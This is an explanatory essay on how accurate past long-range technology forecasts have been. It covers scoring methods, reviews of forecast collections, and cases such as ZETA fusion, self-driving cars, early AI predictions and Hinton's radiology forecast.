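# How reliable technology forecasts are when the trend itself may change

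## What a technology forecast says and how it is judged

Technology forecasting tries to predict what machines and techniques people will have, when they will have them and how widely they will use them. Planners in government and industry have relied on such forecasts for decades, and many look poor in hindsight. In *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) collected expert opinion for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and used it to describe a world in 1984 that included a permanent base on the Moon.

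Some researchers now forecast that AI systems will take over much of the work of AI research, and that the pace of AI progress will change as a result. The expectation that progress will continue at its present rate is also a technology forecast, so if past technology forecasts were often wrong, that record counts against both. But neither can safely be discounted until it is clear what earlier forecasters claimed and how to tell whether they were right.

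### Whether, when and how much

A forecaster may claim that something will happen, that it will happen by a certain date, or that a quantity will reach a certain value. Any of these claims can be about capability (what a technology can do in tests) or adoption (how widely people use it).

In a hypothetical example, a forecaster predicts in 2010 that by 2020 someone will build a machine that picks 1,000 ripe peaches an hour and bruises no more fruit than a trained crew does. The forecaster also predicts that such machines will harvest half the national crop by 2025. In 2019 a firm's machine passes the bruising test, but it picks only 600 peaches an hour. By 2025 growers use the machines for just 4% of the crop, because the rows in most old orchards are too narrow. The forecaster was right about when the machine would arrive, but overestimated its speed and predicted more than twelve times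 the actual adoption. An engineer who wanted to know when the machine could be built would call the forecast good, even though it would be useless to a grower who needed to know how widely it would be used.

People who check old forecasts also have to distinguish between whether a technology exists and whether it is widely used. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018) explains its rules for this with flying cars. A forecast that they would exist by 2010 came true, because someone had developed one by then, but a forecast that they would be commonplace by 2010 failed. The RAND experts sometimes made this distinction too. Gordon and Helmer noticed that their population panel agreed much more about when birth control would be available than about how far people would accept it. Although experts can agree and still be wrong, this is some reason to think adoption is harder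 to forecast than availability.

Forecasts of dates are also easy to confuse with forecasts of quantities. The RAND study put world population at around 8 billion by 2100. Bauman reviewed that forecast for RAND in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, when world population was 7.8 billion, and judged it off by about 80 years. That is fair if the study was forecasting when the population would reach 8 billion, but if it was forecasting the population in 2100, it can't be checked yet.

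A forecast that was close to the true figure can still be judged incorrect, depending on how it is read. Muehlhauser (2019), who commissioned Mullins's study for Open Philanthropy, gives an example in the notes to the original edition of *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*. A 1978 forecast was that 55.2% of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would be registered as employed in 1990. The true figure was 58.5%. Mullins treated the forecast as a claim about the year in which the rate would first reach 55.2%. Because the rate had reached 55% in 1985, five years early, Mullins judged the forecast incorrect.

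### Settling and scoring a forecast

Lead time is the time between making a forecast and the date it concerns. Resolution is the settling of a forecast as true, false or a measured value, by a rule stated beforehand. (Writers on forecasting, Open Philanthropy among them, also use "resolution" for a forecaster's ability to tell events that will happen from events that won't. "Discrimination" is the clearer name for that.)

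A rule for judging a forecast date has to allow some margin, and it makes sense for the margin to grow with lead time. Mullins counted a forecast as a success if the event came within 30% of the lead time on either side. A forecast made in 1990 for the year 2000 passes if the event happens between 1997 and 2003, and a thirty-year forecast is allowed nine years either way. This is stricter than it may sound, because in the RAND study the middle half of the experts' dates spanned a period about as long as the median lead time. On a typical question, at least half of the experts would have missed by more than 30% even if the median date had been exactly right.

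Many forecasts come with a probability, so they can't be judged simply as right or wrong. Calibration measures how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about 70% of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster calls 70% likely will happen. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over all forecasts. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If Ana gives an event a 10% chance, Ben gives it 40%, and it happens, Ana scores 0.81 and Ben scores 0.36 on that forecast.

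| | Ana (10%) | Ben (40%) |
|---|---|---|
| The event happens | (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 | (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36 |
| The event does not happen | (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 | (0.4 − 0)² = 0.16 |

Ben scores better if the event happens, and Ana scores better if it doesn't. One result is weak evidence of who forecast better, because Ana could be right to say 10% even if the event happens. Average scores over many such events are more informative. If one in ten of the events happens, Ana does better, averaging 0.09 to Ben's 0.18. If half of them happen, Ben does better, averaging 0.26 to Ana's 0.41. Their averages are equal when one in four happens.

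Squaring the error means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability she believes. If the true chance of an event is p and she states q, the expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Lower scores are better, and the first term is zero only when q equals p. Statisticians call such a score a proper scoring rule. The second term remains even if she knows the true frequency exactly, and she can reduce it only by learning to distinguish one case from another.

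Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score of this sort because forecasters at the U.S. Weather Bureau could otherwise gain by hedging. In his worked example of ten forecasts, it rained three times. On the scale above, the forecaster scored 0.095, and someone who had said 30% every time would have scored 0.21. (Brier's own figures are 0.19 and 0.42, twice as large, because his formula adds the error on "rain" to the error on "no rain".) He also compared stated with observed frequencies in a longer series of 85 forecasts, which showed that the forecasters were overconfident. When they put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained about half the time.

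The flat 30% in this example is a baseline forecast. A baseline applies a mechanical rule, such as "no change" or "the trend continues", and provides a comparison for human judgement. A score is nearly impossible to interpret without one.

### Why a hit rate says so little

Muehlhauser observes that if half of a forecaster's predictions came true, how well she did depends on whether she made them with 90% or 50% confidence. Her Brier score, where lower is better, would be 0.41 in the first case and 0.25 in the second. If she never stated her confidence, her score can't be calculated.

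A forecaster's record also depends on how difficult the questions were. Anyone can build a good record by predicting that world population will exceed 5 billion in ten years, or be perfectly calibrated by giving fair coins a 50% chance of landing heads. It is therefore misleading to rank a weather forecaster above someone who predicts new social movements because her Brier score is lower, since the weather may simply be easier to predict.

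Open Philanthropy's record shows that how good a forecasting score looks depends on the baseline. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) describes how its staff attach probabilities to the outcomes of grants, such as a 70% chance that a grantee will reach a milestone within a year. By then they had made 2,850 predictions, of which 743 had come due. The staff scored 0.217 overall, where lower is better, and were reasonably well calibrated, except that they were overconfident when they claimed 90% or more. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.250, so the staff beat chance by a modest margin. Their margin would be smaller against someone who knew only how often such predictions come true. If that were 35% of the time, for example, this person could answer 35% to everything and score about 0.23.

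Baselines for technology forecasts mostly come from past cases or measured trends. Taking the outside view means predicting a case from the record of similar cases, called a reference class, rather than from the details of the case itself (the inside view). Any new technology belongs to many reference classes, so the choice of class can change the forecast. Trend extrapolation means forecasting that a measured rate of change will continue.

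A forecast that the pace of progress will change can be shown to be useful only if it turns out to be more accurate than the trend baseline. As long as the old trend holds, the person who extrapolates it will look like the better forecaster.

### Muehlhauser's search for a usable record

These tools should make it possible to score old forecasts, and Muehlhauser tried to do so for forecasts made at least ten years ahead. Most of the arguments he found were anecdotal, with believers listing prescient forecasts and doubters listing silly ones. He then turned to the few studies that had checked large collections of forecasts and commissioned a new one, but concluded that it was difficult to learn much of value from any of them.

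Vague wording was a large part of why forecasts were hard to judge. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 could be checked by measurement. A 1964 forecast that "Reliable weather forecasts will be in use between 1972 and 1988" was harder to check, with no stated standard of accuracy for "reliable". Another forecast from 1964 has automation advancing by 2000 "from many menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that did well only on IQ tests would count.

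Both of these lines come from the RAND study and leave out detail that it contains. The phrase about "high-IQ machines" is from Gordon and Helmer's summary of the world in 2000. It refers to a machine that could answer the questions in standard IQ tests and score above 150, so a machine that did well on IQ tests and nothing else would have counted. The experts' median date for it was 1990. For reliable weather forecasts, each expert gave probabilities for a series of time intervals, and Gordon and Helmer used these to work out roughly the year by which that expert thought the chance reached 50%. The middle half of those years ran from 1972 to 1988, with a median of 1975. The one-line version omits the probabilities and
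 gives only the two dates, which were not the limits of a window in which reliable forecasts would arrive. Gordon and Helmer admitted that many of their questions, perhaps a majority, were ambiguous, and that they had sometimes asked for a specific date for something that would develop gradually.

A forecaster can deal with vague wording by naming judges. One question on the forecasting site Metaculus was whether two groups would produce "fairly convincing evidence" of a new kind of nuclear energy by the end of 2018. Two named people were to decide, and three physicists would vote if those two disagreed. This works, but it takes a lot of effort, and the forecaster then has to predict how the judges will rule as well as how the physics will turn out.

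Even a precise forecast can be impossible to check. One forecast made in 1980 was that 400 cities would have more than a million inhabitants by 2000. The sources Mullins's team found had figures for other years, and there is no settled definition of a city's boundary. Long lead times make checking harder, because an agency may stop measuring something before the forecast falls due.

The forecasts usually omitted probabilities or expressed them in words such as "likely". The notes in Open Philanthropy's edition repeat a well-known story about the danger of such wording. In 1961 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that the Bay of Pigs invasion had a "fair chance" of success. The man who wrote the phrase later said he had meant odds of three to one against.

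The exercises also lacked baselines, and the forecasters had little reason to try hard. In many cases, nobody seems to have planned to check the answers. Few of the exercises were tournaments, in which several people or methods compete on the same questions, so it is hard to tell why some forecasts did better than others. If people who extrapolated trends did better than people who polled experts, their method may have been better, or they may have picked steadier quantities to forecast. To find out which, someone would have to assign methods to forecasters at random.

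Much of the old record therefore cannot show whether long-range forecasts are good or bad, and people who cite it against a new forecast are often relying on a few memorable failures.

The cleanest evidence Muehlhauser could find came from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who collected thousands of probability forecasts on precisely worded political and economic questions. But lead times in Tetlock's later project were mostly one to six months, and in his 2005 results "long-term" usually meant three to five years. Over that range the experts got only slightly worse. On Tetlock's scale, the average gap between their probabilities and the observed frequencies rose from about 15 percentage points to about 16. Tetlock and colleagues published results for longer lead times in 2023.

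The last of Muehlhauser's obstacles is relevance, and it may be the most serious one for forecasting a change in the pace of progress. Tetlock chose questions for which a base rate (how often the event happened within a reference class) could be found. Some of Muehlhauser's own questions at Open Philanthropy assumed that a stable long-run trend would continue, and others concerned events that had never happened before. A reply in the online discussion *How feasible is long range forecasting* objected to asking whether such forecasting is feasible in general, since the answer is trivially yes for some questions and trivially no for others. That seems right. Whether a forecaster scores well on steady quantities or badly on election results, her score is weak evidence about whether she can predict a break in a trend.

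## How accurate large collections of long-range forecasts have been

Several people have checked large batches of old forecasts and counted how many came true. The overall success rates they report range from 3% to 89%. Much of this spread seems to come from which forecasts they chose to check and what they counted as correct, though forecasters also differ in skill.

### One hundred innovations for the year 2000

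Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's *The Year 2000* (1967), a founding text of professional futurism, lists 100 technical innovations that they considered "very likely" before the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) found that fewer than half of these forecasts were good and timely.

Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, describes how Albright reached that figure. Eight experts independently rated each forecast on a five-point scale, where 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 a good one that had come true, 3 "Not Yet", and 4 or 5 a wrong one. A forecast passed if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% did. Forecasts of cheap worldwide communication, business use of computers and satellite broadcasts to the home were among the best rated. Forecasts of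 human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives were rated worst. The experts disagreed most about loosely worded forecasts, such as one about new techniques for keeping fit.

Whether 45% is a bad result depends on how confident Kahn and Wiener were. They said that, in some responsible opinion, each item was very likely to arrive before 2000, and that they would agree for all but 5% to 10% of the list. This could mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the innovations to arrive, or only that they thought most had a good chance. Muehlhauser prefers the first reading because the book has a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, which Kahn and Wiener called even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. Odds between 1:5 and 5:1 correspond to probabilities between 17% and 83%, so Kahn and Wiener must have put everything on the main list above 83%.

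If Kahn and Wiener had assigned 90% to every item, their Brier score would have been 0.45, far worse than the 0.25 for a flat 50%. Even a flat 65% would have scored 0.29. They were therefore overconfident on any plausible reading, although Muehlhauser notes that the book also denies trying to predict any particular aspect of the future. He adds that nobody in 1967 asked other experts about the same 100 items, so we can't tell whether Kahn and Wiener knew more than their contemporaries.

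Accuracy varied widely by field. Albright sorted the forecasts into nine fields and found that about 80% of those in computers and communication were correct, compared with less than about 50% in every other field.

### When the date has to be right too

Fye and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, checked both whether and when each forecast event happened, while Albright's panel judged only whether an innovation had arrived by 2000. Their study for the U.S. Department of Defense covered about 300 technology forecasts and allowed the same 30% margin as Mullins. About 38% to 39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead passed, but only 14% of those with longer lead times did, according to a summary by two U.S. Army scientists, Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. The team later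 enlarged the sample to 1,055 checked forecasts, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), and the shorter-range ones again did better.

Mullins was a co-author of the 2013 paper. For the 2018 study, her team extracted forecasts from 16 documents on technology, population, energy, the economy and other subjects, all with lead times of at least ten years. They could check 435 of the forecasts, and 152 (35%) were accurate. This time accuracy did not fall with lead time. It was 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond that.

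Long-range forecasts are easier to get right by luck because the allowed margin of error grows with lead time. Mullins calculated how often a random guess would pass if the event were equally likely to fall in any year of a 59-year span. A ten-year forecast is allowed a window of seven years, so a guess would pass 7/59 of the time, or about 12%. A thirty-year forecast is allowed 19 years, so a guess would pass about 32% of the time. If both kinds of forecast actually succeed about 35% of the time, thirty-year forecasts are only slightly better than guessing, while ten-year forecasts are much better.

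Averaged over all lead times, random guessing would succeed 21% of the time. Among the methods with larger samples, scenarios (31%), computer models (38%), qualitative trends (42%) and quantitative trends (49%) clearly beat this. Expert opinion succeeded 17% of the time once Mullins had removed outliers, so her figures don't support her conclusion that every method beat guessing. She tested whether each method was *worse* than guessing and found no evidence that it was, but this is not evidence that the method was better.

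Mullins also concludes that trend analysis is more accurate than expert opinion. However, 60 of the 61 expert forecasts came from Gordon and Helmer's 1964 RAND study, and all the qualitative trend forecasts came from a single NASA report, so the comparison is largely between a few documents about different subjects. Mullins's researchers also suspected that they had misunderstood what the experts meant in some of the RAND forecasts counted as failures. One of these predicted that the military would use a light, rocket-type personal weapon by 1984, although the bazooka had existed since 1942.

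In 2013, Fye and colleagues found that the events experts predicted were the most likely to have happened at some point, and concluded that experts are best at judging *if* something will happen while quantitative methods are best at judging *when*. The claim about experts looks weaker after Mullins's follow-up, in which only 19 of 58 expert forecasts had come true by any date, compared with 52 of 78 forecasts based on quantitative trends. This may only reflect how ambitious the RAND panels were, but it leaves little reason to trust experts, as a general rule, on whether something will happen.

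### Military forecasts for 2020

Kott and Perconti report much better results. They collected 81 statements about land warfare in 2020 (in a few cases 2025) from five 1990s sources: a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book by a defence analyst, an Army study project and a novel. Ten senior Army scientists judged the statements, with four to ten judging each one, and they could give partial credit. The average score was 0.76.

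The scoring rules were generous. A statement counted as entirely true if, by 2020, anyone in any technologically developed country had a system that had passed its tests, was for sale or was in experimental use. A system that appeared as early as 1999 would count as a success, whereas under the 30% rule a forecast made in 1995 for 2020 succeeds only if the event happens between about mid-2012 and mid-2027. The 0.76 is therefore not comparable with the 14% that Fye and colleagues found, although Kott and Perconti set the two side by side.

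They chose this rule because they wanted to test forecasts of technology alone, and whether an army buys a weapon also depends on politics and on whether there is a war. In the terms used here, they scored capability and left out adoption. They also dropped statements that were too vague and removed caveats, so that "X may be available if research goes well" became "X will be available". Removing the caveats made the forecasters look more confident than they were and probably lowered the score.

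As in Albright's study, forecasts about information technology were more accurate. Those about sensing, cyber and electronic warfare, and command systems averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Kott and Perconti acknowledge that they didn't count technologies that nobody predicted, a limitation of every study of this kind. The scores therefore don't fall when forecasters miss an important technology.

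### Science-fiction writers and professional futurists

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, asked Arb Research to score predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He wanted forecasters who had thought about the future but had not become famous for being right about it, and he chose these three because they are known as the "Big Three" of science fiction. Arb searched about a third of their nonfiction and none of their novels. It rated each prediction for accuracy and difficulty. The difficulty scale ran from things that were already generally known, through speculation in line with a trend, to predictions made without a trend as a guide.

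Asimov and Clarke were right on about half of their predictions that looked at least thirty years ahead, and Heinlein on about 35%. Karnofsky found Asimov's correct predictions impressive and Heinlein's mostly obvious, such as the claim that there would be no time travel. Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3’s predictive performance*, reported Arb's verdict that the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

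Dan Luu, a software engineer, started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and got far lower figures. Luu scored the inventor Ray Kurzweil at 7%, the physicist Michio Kaku at 3% and the business writer Patrick Dixon at 10%. Others, including Alvin Toffler, who wrote *Future Shock*, mostly made predictions too vague to score. For comparison, Luu added some people remembered as good predictors. Steve Yegge, a programmer who had worked at Amazon and Google, scored 50%. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100%, mostly by betting against other people's rash predictions.

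### Why the hit rates differ so much

| Study | Forecasts | Lead time | What counted as right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 | Up to 33 years | Arrived by 2000, on the average rating of eight experts | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300 | Mostly under 20 years | Arrived within 30% of the lead time | 38–39% up to ten years, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 435 | Ten years or more | Arrived within 30% of the lead time | 35% |
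| Kott and Perconti | 81 | 20–30 years | Existed anywhere by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |
| Arb Research | Hundreds | 30 years or more | Scorers judged it correct | About 35% to 50% |
| Luu | Books and lists by well-known futurists | Various | Luu judged it correct | 3% to 10% where scoreable |

The measured success rate depends heavily on which forecasts are chosen. For technology forecasts more than about ten years ahead, it was 14% in the study by Fye and colleagues and 37% in the later study by Mullins, although both studies used the same margin and Mullins had worked on both. Open Philanthropy had picked the documents for the later study partly for their analytical rigour, which may account for some of the gap. Luu instead looked at well-known futurists, who can become well known by making startling claims, whether or not the claims come true.

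The scoring method can matter even more. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis credited Kurzweil with 86% accuracy, based on 115 correct predictions out of 147 and another 12 that were "essentially correct". Luu checked the Wikipedia list that Diamandis had pointed to and got 7%. Both figures are for the same forecaster, so a difference in skill cannot explain the gap. Kott and Perconti's results also vary with the scoring rule. Their 81 statements earn 76% credit on average, but the success rate is 81% if half credit or more counts as a success, and 89% if a forecast only needs to have pointed to a line of research that still looks promising.

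Arb is the only group here that tried to rate how difficult the predictions were, and it had to do so decades after they were made, knowing what had happened. These ratings are not very reliable. Karnofsky had chosen one of Clarke's predictions as an example of a hard one. A rescoring then lowered it to the middle of the five-point difficulty scale, and he disagreed with the change.

Of these evaluators, only Mullins used a numerical baseline, and hers was a random date. Forecasts by an informed person in 1970 who expected population growth and computing trends to continue would have been a much harder baseline to beat.

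### Karnofsky against Luu

Karnofsky was answering a common objection that past thinkers predicted the future so badly that we should ignore forecasts of advanced AI. He replied that the record looks "fine". The three writers he assessed were guessing casually and gave no probabilities and little argument, yet two of them got about half of their long-range predictions right. Forecasts of transformative AI involve much more work, so he expects them to do better. Even if they are only as good as Asimov's, or as bad as Heinlein's, he thinks that is reason enough to take the possibility seriously.

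Luu was asking which methods of prediction deserve trust. The futurists who did badly tended to apply one big idea to everything, often the idea that exponential growth would continue. They tended to know little about each subject and rarely examined their past mistakes. Those who did well knew a field in depth and learned from their errors.

Most of the two sets of counts are compatible because they cover different people, but both include Kurzweil. Karnofsky, relying on other assessments, places Kurzweil's record between "mediocre" and "fine", describing his forecasts as too aggressive but with notable hits. The disagreement over his record is partly about how much credit a near miss deserves.

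Karnofsky and Luu disagree most about what past results imply for a new forecast. Karnofsky thinks that if casual guesses do tolerably well, careful ones should do better. Luu thinks accuracy depends on the method, so a careful forecast that relies on a bad method will still be bad. Kaku's book is a difficult case for Karnofsky's view, because it drew on interviews with more than 150 scientists and Luu scored it at 3%, although Luu had read only about half of it.

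Karnofsky seems right that the record doesn't justify ignoring all long-range forecasts, since some people made specific, surprising predictions decades ahead that came true. But his stronger claim that the record is fine needs a baseline, and he concedes that there isn't one. Asimov's 50% success rate can't serve as the probability that a forecast about AI is right, because it depends on the mix of easy and hard things he chose to predict. Luu's advice about deep knowledge is plausible, but the good predictors in the sample are people Luu remembered for having been right, which Luu admits could bias the comparison. Testing the advice would require finding everyone with deep knowledge who made predictions, including people who have since been forgotten.

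### Steady trends

In three of these studies, forecasts about computing and information were more accurate than other forecasts. Albright's explanation is that computers and communications were already getting steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, so a forecaster could see where they were heading. Fye and colleagues could not explain from their data why forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than those about other technologies, and Kott and Perconti call the reasons "far from obvious".

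Albright's explanation is probably part of the answer. But the three studies aren't independent tests of it, because they cover overlapping decades of the same long improvement in computing. They mostly show that forecasters who relied on that trend did well while it lasted. Information forecasts may also have been easier to fulfill. "Pervasive business use of computers" was already under way in 1967 and could come true in many ways, whereas a forecast of a laser weapon on an aircraft requires one specific device to work.

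Trends also account for many of the failures in Luu's review, because extrapolation works only if the forecaster has measured the trend correctly and it continues. In 1970, Toffler invited readers to extrapolate the top speed of travel, which had risen from 100 miles an hour in the 1880s to 18,000 miles an hour in orbit. Kurzweil expected life expectancy to be rising by more than a year every year within a decade of 2001. He put the gain at the time at almost half a year per year, but Luu finds it was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide.

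Discounting all bold forecasts equally improves accuracy overall but reduces it in fields where a strong trend made the bold forecasts good. If a reader of *The Year 2000* had known that only 45% of the forecasts would succeed, and had cut every probability from 90% to 45%, the Brier score for the computing forecasts, 80% of which were correct, would have worsened from 0.17 to 0.28. In a field with 40% correct, the score would have improved from 0.49 to 0.24.

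A bold forecast may describe a world very different from the present, or it may require a departure from the current trend. Cheap worldwide communication was bold in the first sense but needed only a continuation of existing trends, so the record gives little reason to discount such forecasts heavily. Forecasts without a trend behind them, such as human hibernation, have done worse. None of these studies has a separate category for forecasts that a steady trend would speed up or slow down. Arb's "above trend" category comes closest, but for Asimov it contained just one failure, which is far too few to estimate how much to discount forecasts of this kind.

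### Too early or too late

Fye and colleagues found that forecasts were as likely to put an event too late as too early, and Mullins reports the same for her long-range sample. For scenarios and models the median error was zero, and for quantitative trends the events came 1.75 years later than predicted. In *Futurism's Track Record*, written before he commissioned any study, Muehlhauser instead had the impression that futurists judge what is feasible quite well but are often too optimistic about timelines.

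These results seem to contradict Muehlhauser's impression, but they leave out the forecasts most likely to support it. Nobody can calculate a timing error for something that hasn't happened. In Mullins's sample only 236 of the 423 forecasts that she analysed had a date of occurrence. Most of the remaining 187 were presumably too early, if the events ever happen at all. If all of them were, and the other 236 divided evenly, about 72% of the forecasts would have been too early. (The true figure is probably lower, because some forecasts said that a condition would persist, and Mullins did not look for a date when those failed.)

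The RAND experts' forecasts show how misleading it can be to judge accuracy only by the events that happened. Of their 58 forecasts, 39 had not come true. The predicted events that did happen came about six years earlier than forecast on average, so the experts look cautious if only those events are counted.

The finding of balanced errors is therefore a reason not to add a fixed number of years to every bold date. But the many forecast events that did not arrive suggest that it is often right to lower the probability that an event happens by the date given. When a forecast gives a bold date with great confidence, readers should usually do this, while leaving some chance that the event comes sooner.

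## Predictions that came too early and predictions that came too late

If a forecaster's own words and reasons survive, a single case can help explain why the forecast failed, which a hit rate can't. In four well-known cases, forecasters expected a technology much sooner than it came, and in four others they expected it much later or never. Most of these errors have one of five causes: the forecaster mistook a demonstration for a product, mistook one solved part for the whole, assumed that adoption would keep up with capability, mistook steady exponential growth for linear growth, or did not know about a mechanism that someone later discovered.

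### Demonstrations taken for products

In January 1958 Sir John Cockcroft, director of Britain's atomic research laboratory at Harwell, showed reporters a fusion machine called ZETA. It passed a large electric current through deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, inside a ring-shaped chamber, while magnetic fields kept the hot gas off the walls. According to Time, the gas reached 5 million °C, stayed off the walls for up to five thousandths of a second and gave off neutrons.

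Deuterium nuclei release neutrons when they fuse, but a powerful electrical discharge can also produce neutrons in other ways. The scientists had cautioned in writing that they had not definitely proved that the neutrons they detected came from fusion. According to *Sixty years ago*, a short history from the international fusion project ITER, some 400 reporters demanded a straight answer, and Cockcroft said he was "90 percent certain" that they did. The next morning's *Daily Sketch* announced "A Sun of our own!" Within months, further measurements showed that he was wrong, and he had to withdraw the claim.

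Cockcroft said in Time that fusion power could not possibly take less than ten years and might take 50, and that "twenty plus" was the most reasonable guess. People now remember him as having simply promised it in twenty. According to the same article, the gas would have to be above 100 million degrees, some twenty times hotter than in ZETA, before fusion gave back even the energy it consumed. His upper limit of 50 years passed in 2008, and in 2026 no fusion plant sells electricity.

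The forecast went wrong in the step from neutrons to a power station. ZETA had not shown the kind of fusion a power station would need, and its design turned out to be a dead end. From the late 1960s a different design, the tokamak, was the most promising, according to ITER's *Fusion and The Queen*. R. S. Pease, who later directed Britain's Culham fusion laboratory, wrote in the foreword to Hendry and Lawson's *Fusion Research in the UK 1945-1960* (1993) that excitement had overridden the judgement of the people in charge.

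Forecasters of driverless cars had a much better demonstration to work from. By mid-2015 Google's test cars had driven about a million miles on public roads, with a person ready to take over. Chris Urmson, who ran the project, told a TED conference that his 11-year-old son was due to take a driving test in four and a half years. MyJoyOnline reported that he then said, "My team are committed to making sure that doesn't happen." Google's *Q&A with Chris Urmson, Head of the Self-Driving Car Project* (2015) repeated the aim. A year later, *Ford says it will have a fully autonomous car by 2021* (Durbin, 2016) reported that Ford had promised a car with no steering wheel or pedals within five years, first for ride-hailing and later for sale to consumers. Ford's *Looking Further* made a narrower promise, that the car would drive itself only within mapped areas.

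These were goals and plans more than forecasts, although many readers took them as such. The demonstrations had a person in the driver's seat who could take over, while the product had to work without one. A car that needs help once in a thousand miles makes an impressive demonstration, but it can't safely drive alone until it can also handle the rare situations.

Ford missed its date, and in 2022 Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, the company developing Ford's self-driving system. But Waymo, as Google's project is now called, had opened driverless rides to the public around Phoenix in October 2020. Waymo's cars still had steering wheels, but the service was otherwise roughly what Ford had described, and it opened slightly before Ford's date. Urmson was off by about a year if he meant that such a service would exist somewhere, but by much more if he meant that ordinary teenagers would no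 longer need to learn to drive.

The Los Angeles Times was premature in declaring sceptics of self-driving cars right. In January 2024, its *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* described them as "ultimately validated" because authorities had ordered robotaxis off the streets. The order in California applied to Cruise, and its rival Waymo kept expanding. Waymo reached 14 cities in September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*) and 15 by the end of October (Infobae, 2026, *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo*). In California, it provided 1.53 million driverless rides in September 2026, 50% more than a year before (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

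The service is still a tiny part of American car travel and is expensive to run. Hubbard found that in the third quarter of 2026, 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California had no passenger aboard, and remote staff had to help a car about four times for every 100 rides. Hong (2026) reported in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* that the division of Alphabet that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion that quarter on revenue of $372 million. So the capability arrived close to the promised dates in one favourable place, but adoption is many years behind what people took the promises to mean.

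### One solved part taken for the whole

In a lecture in November 1957, Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, presented four predictions he had made with the computer scientist Allen Newell. Two of these were that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion and that a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. Conversable Economist (2020), an economics blog, reprints the predictions and the evidence for them. One computer was designing small electric motors for a manufacturer, another played a fair game of checkers, several knew the rudiments of chess, and one at the University of Illinois composed music. Simon and Newell based their dates on these programs and on "the speed with which research in this field is progressing".

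The chess prediction came true thirty years late, in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. In 1996, a program settled the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra. If that result was important enough to count, the prediction about a theorem came true almost as late.

Simon went further in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), expecting machines to be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, wrote in *Computation: Finite and Infinite Machines* (1967) that people would largely solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. In 1985, however, no machine could do the work of a cleaner or a receptionist, and thirty years after Minsky's book computers still could not reliably recognise everyday objects in photographs. By 1967, programs at MIT could do first-year calculus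 problems and geometric puzzles from intelligence tests. Those are hard for people, so it was natural to expect that machines would go on to do easier things.

Both men extrapolated from tasks with clear rules and a small, known set of moves to tasks that have neither. Newell spent much of his later career on this difference. According to the memoir of him in the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1997), after the first successes he concentrated on the limitations that kept the early programs from growing into a general theory of the mind. Deep Blue fulfilled the chess prediction but brought general ability little closer, because it could only play chess.

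Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, made a similar inference on a smaller scale. At a conference in Toronto in 2016 he said, "People should stop training radiologists now." In the fuller quotation in Inside Story, he said it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, then added that it might take ten. Deep learning had recently transformed image recognition, which is central to radiologists' work. The economist Gans, who was in the room, recalls that nobody on stage objected and that he found the argument compelling.

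Gans distinguishes between Hinton's prediction, that AI would take over diagnosis from images, and his advice, that hospitals should stop training people. The prediction did well in a narrow sense. Mousa, in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, notes that by 2017 a model called CheXNet could detect pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. But most such models look for one finding in one type of image, and their accuracy can fall by up to 20 percentage points on scans from a different hospital. Reading images is also only part of the job, and took up 36% of radiologists' time in a 2012 study of three hospitals.

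The advice was bad, at least for the United States. An economist quoted in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) says the number of active radiologists there has grown by about 10% in ten years. Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, and employers had 7,469 radiology jobs open in May 2026. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* cites an official projection that radiology employment will rise another 5% by 2034. Hinton has since said that he was speaking only of image analysis. Read that way, most of the prediction holds, but a young doctor writing in The New Republic knew several people who chose other careers because of predictions like his.

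Adoption also lagged. Mousa cites a 2024 estimate that 48% of American radiologists used AI at all. American public insurance pays for a scan only if a licensed doctor does the final reading, and some malpractice insurers refuse to cover diagnoses that software makes alone. AuntMinnie's opinion piece *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* quotes the head of New York City's public hospitals as saying that AI could already replace "a great deal of radiologists", and disputes the claim.

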